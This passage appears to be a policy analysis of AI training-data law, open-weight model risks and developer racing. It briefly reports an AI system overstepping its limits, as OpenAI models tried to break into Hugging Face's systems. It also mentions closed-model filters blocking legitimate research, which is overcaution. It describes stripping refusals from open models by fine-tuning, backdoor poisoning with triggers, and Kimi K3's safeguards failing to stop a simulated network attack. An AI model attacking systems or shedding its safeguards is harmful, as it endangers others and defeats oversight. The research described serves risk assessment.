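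Since March, the Pentagon has greatly expanded its use of commercial models. In May it announced agreements to bring several companies' AI systems onto its classified Impact Level 6 and 7 networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). By September 1, service members could use special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work (Fortune, 2026). Later that month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' after a dispute over usage limits. He called relying on a single model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

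These announcements are about using models, and there is no public confirmation that any company has begun training one on classified files. If several suppliers go ahead with training, the Pentagon will have several sets of weights to guard.

In October the Pentagon also announced a pilot program that will use AI to help manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). More accurate labels would make it easier to keep secret files out of a widely shared model. But if the system gave a secret report too low a label and the Pentagon then trained a model on it, correcting the label afterward would not remove the secret from the model's weights.

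## What the law allows when training on non-public data

Nobody has a general legal right to keep their data out of a model's training. People who object must rely on a mix of privacy, bankruptcy, contract and copyright law. Most of the rights these provide are more effective before training than after.

Suppose a budgeting app goes out of business and the administrator winding it up sells customers' spending records and their chats with support staff to an AI developer. The customers' chances of stopping the sale or undoing the training depend heavily on where the app was based.

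### Purpose limits and legitimate interests in Europe

If the app was based in Berlin, the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects its customers. A company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not later use it in an incompatible way. Compatibility depends on how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data is, how people came to share it and how the new use could affect them. Helping someone stick to a grocery budget has little to do with training a chatbot, so the developer would probably fail this test. Constantin likewise argues that failed startups in general cannot sell rights they never had.

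The developer also needs its own legal basis for using the records. It could ask every former customer for consent, but many would refuse or never answer. Developers therefore often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires passing a three-step test instead of getting consent. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how the test applies to AI. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators.

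The developer first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, and building a chatbot to help users can qualify. It must then show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach its goal. A developer that bought the budgeting records would have to explain why it couldn't use invented records or pay volunteers for theirs. Finally, the customers' interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's. This depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, given factors such as whether their data was public and whether they had a relationship with the developer. The app's customers gave private information to a different company, so this step would be the hardest for the developer.

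Legitimate interests alone do not permit a company to use the chats that contain health data, such as one in which a customer told support staff that chemotherapy had left her short of money.

The EDPB said that developers may use the test, but it did not find that any of them had passed it. AI companies welcomed the opinion because it confirmed that they could train without consent. Fortune's *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson who also complained of "many months of unnecessary delay".

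### Public posts in Ireland and Cologne

Europe's main disputes have concerned public posts, which are an easier case for developers than private records. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts collected between May 7 and August 1. A regulator can therefore act quickly by seeking an urgent order. The commission's full inquiry, which began in April 2025, has been much slower and, according to Constantin, was still under way in September 2026.

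Meta won a similar dispute in Germany. The company planned to start training on May 27, 2025, using public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults, and a consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on May 23. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive option that would be equally effective. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users being able to object or make their posts private. Because the group had asked for an urgent order, the court made only a preliminary assessment.

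The Cologne ruling would be of little help to the buyer of the budgeting records, because they were never public and customers who deleted the app years ago may not hear of the sale in time to object.

### The proposal to ease the GDPR

European governments want to make the legal basis for AI training more certain. On October 21, 2026, member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU presents as a simplification (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new GDPR article would expressly allow companies to use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

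The change is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate with the European Commission.

Privacy campaigners strongly oppose the plan, which noyb's *AI* (2026) calls "digital expropriation". noyb's founder, Max Schrems, warned that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). His warning seems to go further than the text Cornelißen describes, because the new article refers to the existing test, which still requires a developer to weigh people's interests against its own. But the article would make it harder to argue that AI training is not a legitimate interest in the first place. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also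 notes that the package would protect trade secrets while weakening privacy.

The member states did resist one change that could have mattered more to the budgeting app's customers. They kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission had proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. Under the proposed definition, a buyer of records without names could more easily have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

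### When the model itself is personal data

If the developer has already trained on the records, the customers' rights over the finished model depend on whether it still contains their personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it or to get such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Hamburg's privacy regulator had argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, because they hold only numbers that represent fragments of words, but the EDPB rejected this as a general rule.

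Extraction experiments can therefore serve as legal evidence. Because repetition makes leaks much more likely, a developer that removed duplicates before training would have a stronger case that its model is anonymous than one that trained on 60 monthly statements with the same home address. Using differential privacy with a low ε and testing the model against known attacks would also help.

The EDPB considers what should happen if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

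| Situation after unlawful training | Effect on later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes this use unlawful too |
| Another company runs a model that still contains personal data | Regulators consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the original breach should not affect it |

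The last row gives developers a good reason to protect people's data, but it also allows a company to profit from unlawful training. Regulators can still punish the company for the training itself. The EDPB's list of possible measures includes fines and, depending on the facts, an order to erase the dataset or even the model.

### The privacy policy in a US bankruptcy

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. If the app was American, the customers' position would depend heavily on what its privacy policy promised. Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) explains that a bankrupt company whose policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders can sell it only if a court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman, then finds that the sale would not break other laws and approves it.

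If a company's privacy policy lets it transfer customer data in a sale of the business, as xAI's does, the company may not need an ombudsman. Customers' protection can therefore depend on a clause that few of them have read.

The ombudsman advises the court on how much privacy customers could lose or gain. The court may appoint this person as little as seven days before the hearing, according to the text of the law on FindLaw, which leaves very little time to examine millions of records. Still, ombudsmen's reports have dealt with the private information of hundreds of millions of consumers, according to Bradley, who collected the reports from 141 court dockets between 2005 and 2020.

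Many of these sales follow conditions that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, negotiated in 2000. Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' information and then tried to sell it. The FTC sued and agreed to allow a sale only if the information went with the whole business, to a buyer in a related market that would keep Toysmart's promises. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes these conditions as the template still used for sales that violate a privacy policy. An AI developer that wants only the budgeting app's records would not meet the conditions, although a judge could approve other terms.

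The bankruptcy rule also has large gaps. It covers promises a company makes to individuals when "offering a product or a service", as quoted in Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy*, so it does not protect employees. The legal definition of personal information also covers only information tied to products and services for personal, family or household use. A startup that sold payroll software to other companies, perhaps one whose records SpaceX has discussed buying, could hold thousands of workers' salaries that the rule does not cover.

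### How the Spirit Airlines sale changed

Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records is the closest real case. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, August 2026) reported that the sale did not include personally identifiable information, according to a court filing. But the records contained a lot of it before processing. *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* (The Next Web) reported that the schedule of assets listed 175,658 employee records and more than 3.4 million payroll records.

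The same August agreement let Google choose and pay the contractor that would remove identifying details. It also required the contractor to keep each unnamed person's records linked, including emails, support tickets and pay. These links make the archive useful for training agents because they show how a task moved from one system to another, but they also make people easier to identify. A colleague who remembers who worked on a particular diverted flight might recognize that person in the schedule, then follow the links to their other records.

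The flight attendants' union objected that the agreement protected customers much better than staff. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* quotes the union's complaint that the data was "disproportionately employee-facing". More than 100 members of Congress also criticized the sale, and Google agreed to stricter terms. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google would not receive employees' health data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records or identity documents. An independent assessor chosen together with the union would review the processed data, and Google promised not to try to identify anyone.

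On November 17, 2026, Judge Sean Lane approved Spirit's $10 million sale of data to Google. The ombudsman had already reported that the two companies had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. A competing bidder, micro1, had offered $12.5 million and proposed an ombudsman chosen by Spirit's advisers, according to The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit’s records*.

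The November plan still aims to preserve links among the records, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, so some of the original risk remains. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to reconnect such data once others copy, license or steal it. Experts in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* worried instead that removing too much personal information could make the records less useful to the buyer.

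The objections changed the terms of the sale but did not stop it. The employees also had a union with lawyers and public support. The budgeting app's customers don't know one another, so they would depend much more on the ombudsman and the judge.

### Contracts, trade secrets and deletion orders

A customer could sue the app's company for breaching its privacy policy, but the company has no money left, and the AI developer never promised her anything. She may also struggle to prove a financial loss. A bank that had shared its fraud-detection rules with the company under a confidentiality agreement would be in a stronger position. US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The bank could ask a court to stop the developer from using the rules if the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the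 company had a duty to keep them secret.

Trade-secret law protects the customers much less. Their spending habits are private, but keeping them secret usually has no commercial value to the customers. The customer database may even be the app's trade secret, which would make it an asset the administrator can sell.

The FTC can require a company to destroy a model built with wrongly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any models it had built with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. These orders remove the benefit of the data, which a company could keep if it only had to pay a fine.

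The FTC would find it harder to get such an order against the AI developer that bought the budgeting records. Everalbum and WW had dealt directly with the people whose data they used, while the developer made no promises to the app's customers. The FTC would probably have to show that using the records was itself unfair, or that the developer had deceived somebody. Destroying a large general-purpose model over a tiny share of its training data would also seem disproportionate to many judges, so the threat is more credible for a small model built mainly from the disputed records.

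Federal policy has also moved in developers' favor. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review past orders that place an undue burden on AI innovation. If the FTC decides not to act, customers cannot enforce the federal law themselves. However, states have similar laws, including those that Virginia and Oregon are applying to Grok's images.

Private lawsuits can lead to deletion too, but not necessarily of the model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy its models.

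### Whether memorized text is a copy

Copyright offers another way to challenge a finished model, if courts accept that a model contains copies of what it has memorized. A Munich court accepted this in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from all their training data and do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask the models to produce.

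The court ruled for GEMA on both points. It found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, and that this counts as copying even though the text exists only as probabilities. European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The court held that this exception covers copies made to prepare the analysis but not lyrics that remain in the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because users had entered only simple prompts. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

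A week earlier, London's High Court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the judge held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model did not store or reproduce them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal. The two cases involved different laws, and the evidence also differed because GEMA could show the court nearly exact lyrics produced by ChatGPT. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a Harry Potter book from three commercial models. Extraction results like these would fit the Munich court's reasoning much better than the London court's.

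American judges have focused on whether training is fair use, a broad exception to copyright. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on the books at issue was fair use. In the Meta case, the judge noted that the company's Llama model could not be made to produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. In the Anthropic case, the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies. Neither decision therefore covers a company whose model reproduces whole chapters for its users.

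Copyright would give the budgeting app's customers very little protection. A customer who wrote a long and original complaint may own the copyright in it, but a list of purchases has no author, and a short support message may be too ordinary to qualify. Customers could still cite the Munich ruling, because a court that accepts that a model's weights contain lyrics may also accept that they contain a customer's address.

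### The dispute over disclosure

None of these rights helps customers who never learn that a developer used their data. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's list of 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the data was collected. A former customer of a budgeting app might find the app named in such a summary, but she would not learn from it whether her own record was included.

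xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is a reasonable concern, since a competitor that learns which archive improved Grok could go to the same seller. xAI also claimed that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to publish information, and that terms such as "dataset" were too vague.

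Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He treated the required summaries as commercial information that helps consumers choose between models, and did not accept that California was trying to influence Grok's opinions. He noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets could qualify as trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too generally.

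California could still lose the case. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech, but not the likelihood it needed for an early order blocking the law. Further evidence could show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than necessary. SpaceX's AI unit has appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a November 18 request for the appeals court to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, so the law remains enforceable.

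Supporters of the law object to a company turning other people's information into its own secret. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an AI policy group, makes this argument and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that developers control nearly everything the public knows about how they build their models. The trade-secret argument is also weaker against a summary than against a full inventory, since a developer can give the size of its datasets in general ranges and doesn't have to publish the data or its methods for selecting it.

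More detailed disclosure would be harder to justify. Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that the necessary information often does not exist, because nobody keeps a complete register of copyright owners. Large companies could also bear the cost more easily than small ones. The objection about missing ownership information is much weaker for purchased archives, since a developer that paid for a failed company's records knows who sold them.

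As a compromise, a developer could publish a summary and give the full list to a regulator or independent auditor, who could check it without revealing it to competitors. European regulators can already demand a developer's internal documents when they investigate. But an inspector still has to determine whether the list is complete. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used so few "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

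## Open-weight models and the case for openness

A court or regulator can order a developer to change or delete a model, but the order achieves little if the developer has already published the weights, because other people have copies that the developer doesn't control. Critics of open models worry about this permanence, while many users see it as an advantage.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

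A developer that keeps its weights private can screen requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen a weak guardrail and withdraw a dangerous model. In January 2026, for example, X restricted Grok's image tool, and the number of sexualized images fell sharply. If xAI had published the tool's weights, people could have kept making the images on their own computers.

Anyone with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing requests. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China estimates that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. A developer can forbid misuse in its license, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce. Companies that host open models for others could do some monitoring, because they know which models they run,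 but they cannot see copies on private machines either. Filtering the training data therefore matters more for open models.

The same permanence can be useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that an open model gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. For example, a hospital that has spent a year testing a model can keep using that exact version.

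### Scrutiny, cost and power

Outside researchers can examine an open model directly instead of trusting its developer's description. Diwan and colleagues could look for memorized text in VaultGemma because Google had published the model. Developers of closed models regularly retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the studies that used them. Their filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulations of abusive behavior online.

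Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can use the open weights to test whether these models leak private data, but they can't look up whose data the developers used.

Open models are also cheaper, although the saving varies. AISI compared pairs of open and closed models on the cost of security tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older closed model of similar ability. Another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which covers a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the cost of open models at about a tenth of the closed price in some uses.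 Low prices help attackers as well as small clinics and schools.

The argument about power is that a closed developer alone decides what its model will do, so if a handful of companies controlled every capable model, they could decide this for nearly everyone. They could also raise prices or cut off a customer. With open weights, other people can set different limits and serve groups that large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal.

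But users of open models still depend on whoever can afford to train the next one. A company can keep a model it has downloaded, but it has no right to later versions. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that openness will do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power. The House committees report that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

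Openness can help defenders too, since a closed model may refuse to analyze an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Why businesses are turning to models they can run themselves

Privacy has become one of the main commercial arguments for open models. The biggest controversy began in June 2026 with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Fable and Mythos models. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a business adviser describing an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies reveal proprietary knowledge to the AI they pay for. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, gave a similar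 warning. Microsoft and Palantir both sell AI products, so they have an interest in this message.

By September, some large customers were demanding assurances about their data or limiting which models their employees could use for which tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. But both collect metadata about how customers use their products, and little is publicly known about what it contains. The restrictions show that companies fear losing control of their data, but they are not evidence that either developer has broken its promise.

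The dispute is hard to settle because some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A provider that stores nothing can check each request as it arrives, but it can't go back and find a hacker who split an attack into 50 innocent-looking questions. In August, OpenAI reaffirmed that it offers business customers zero data retention. It also previewed a feature called Private Safety Processing, which lets customers keep the stored data themselves.

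A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to rely on any of these promises, because its data never reaches the developer. But the developer also can't detect misuse, so it has less control over what users do with the model. A bank can add its own filters and keep its own logs, and may end up with more control over its staff's use of AI than before, but a criminal using the same model has no reason to add these safeguards.

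Running a model privately also takes expertise and may mean accepting a less capable one. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the security firm Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility". A business that stores its own data can make the same kind of mistake that exposed Meta's recordings.

Many companies use open models without getting the full privacy benefit. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Fireworks' customers send their data to Fireworks instead of to the model's developer, so they still have to trust a provider.

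Most of the leading open models are Chinese. A company that runs one on isolated machines sends no data to China, but it depends on training it can't inspect. The House committees warn that the behavior of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues make this plausible, because a model with a planted trigger behaves normally until it encounters the trigger. The same risk applies to any model whose training data outsiders can't see, including American ones.

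### Applying the marginal-risk test to two harms

Whether these benefits justify releasing a model depends partly on how much harm the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of this marginal risk into six steps. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete, so those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

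| Step | Sexualized images of real people | Advice on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter photographs of people they know or of celebrities | A novice tries to make a known pathogen |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already existed, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images | Much of the information is on the internet, but attacks are very rare |
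| 3. List existing defenses | Platforms remove images | Laboratory work is difficult, and some materials are hard to get |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Non-experts can make images of a chosen person, and there are real victims | Two 2024 studies found no significant advantage over using the internet |
| 5. Ask how easily defenses can adapt | Restricting the models is infeasible because many run on a phone or laptop, but platforms can act against distribution | Governments and suppliers can strengthen controls on materials |
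| 6. State the assumptions | People will keep misusing models already released, and can move to private channels that platforms and laws may not reach | Models supply information but not practical laboratory skill |

Kapoor and colleagues completed an analysis of the image case and concluded that open models added considerable risk. They did not complete one for biological weapons, so parts of that column are inferences from their remarks and from the threat that OpenAI later tested.

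The answers differ partly because the harms differ in frequency. Fake sexual images are common, so researchers can count victims and see what a new tool changed. Successful biological attacks are so rare that not having seen one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a release raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 100,000. That would add an expected ten deaths a year, but researchers could not detect such a small change in the record of past attacks. They therefore have to test what models can do and estimate the risk from there.

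The harm attributed to an open model also depends on the baseline. Open image models as a group have done a great deal of harm compared with photo editors, but one more may add little to the harm from those people have already downloaded. For biological weapons, the newest release could matter most if it is the first open model to give practical help in the laboratory.

Closed models can also be unsafe. Grok's image tool was closed when it produced its sexualized images. The advantage of a closed release is that the owner can restrict the model afterward, which helps only if the owner does so.

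The framework does not weigh marginal risk against benefits. Releasing a useless model isn't worthwhile even if the marginal risk is low, and a higher marginal risk might be acceptable if the model would do a lot of good.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the marginal-risk test to its own open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model can do once someone removes its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

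Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. The researchers then trained it to improve at biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" biological risk, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model already available.

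The cybersecurity training made little difference. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

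Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and OpenAI released it. Their comparison is much better evidence than a refusal rate, although OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers didn't give the competing open models the same harmful training they gave gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker with more data or better tools might have made gpt-oss more capable than the researchers did.

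The result also depended on which models existed in August 2025. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases can add up over many releases. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models now match what the best public closed models could do several months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using an index of general ability. The lag for each open model is the number of days between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well.

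Government and independent testers have measured skill at cyberattacks separately. AISI published its first estimate in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the newest leading open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a closed model from June.

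| Source | Ability | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 2 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Cyberattacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 4 to 5 months |

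The general gap has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider. For cyberattacks, AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, and it has stayed roughly there since.

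A delay of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested how far models could get in attacking a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the leading American models managed to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

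But Kimi K3 did complete the network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network was weakly defended and nobody was monitoring it for intruders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended one. Closed models have advanced since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, successfully attacked a much better-defended network in every completed run.

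This progress has made part of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 case outdated. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other tools, so these break-ins do not measure marginal risk. But it is no longer safe to assume that criminals can't make practical use of open models.

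Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. This still holds for defenders who use the best closed models, but their lead lasts only a few months. AISI treats that lead as time to prepare. On this view, the guardrails on closed models mostly delay access to dangerous abilities, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their systems.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. AISI's July comparison covers only cyberattacks, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. OpenAI had already treated its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High risk for biology in July 2025. If biological ability has kept pace with general ability, the best open models have probably passed that level by now, and the reassuring results for gpt-oss do not apply to them.

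The same progress has strengthened the case for openness, though it has also increased the risks of open release. In 2024, a company that chose an open model for privacy often had to accept much weaker performance. Such a company now gives up less performance on most office work.

### US policy since the 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government early access to powerful models for cybersecurity tests.

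The administration then seemed to change its mind about including open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on August 5 that the system would leave them out. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported plans to include them once they matched the most advanced models. The White House finalized the rules in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the choice of models among the unknowns.

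An exemption would be hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can still restrict a closed model if testers find a serious problem after its release, but an open model has to be tested before release. A voluntary American system also has little influence over Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models.

Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open models over the summer but decided against it. The White House has not treated them as a strategic priority either. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that the White House left them off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

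The House committees want a more active policy. Their November report recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open models and finding out where the Chinese models are already in use, which is hard because a company can rename a model and put it inside another product. The committees found that no American open model could compete on both price and performance. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, but it is still about three months behind the leading Chinese model on Raschka's index.

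## Whether competition forces developers to loosen limits

Developers often defend looser limits by pointing to their rivals. If a company spends an extra three months testing a model, or its chatbot refuses requests that a competitor's will answer, its customers may leave. The company would then have less money for safety research and less say in how the industry develops, and the public would use the looser product anyway.

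This argument combines the claims that rivalry pushes companies to loosen their limits and that a company that resists will lose. These claims need different evidence.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

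A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If *e* = 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how able either team is. Each team then cares only about its chance of winning safely. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 45% chance of winning safely.

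Now A cuts its safety level to 0.8. B wins only if its ability exceeds A's by more than 0.1, which happens 40.5% of the time, so A wins the other 59.5%. A's chance of winning safely rises to 0.595 × 0.8, or 47.6%. B's falls to about 36%, and B can recover some of the loss by making the same cut.

| Safety levels | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
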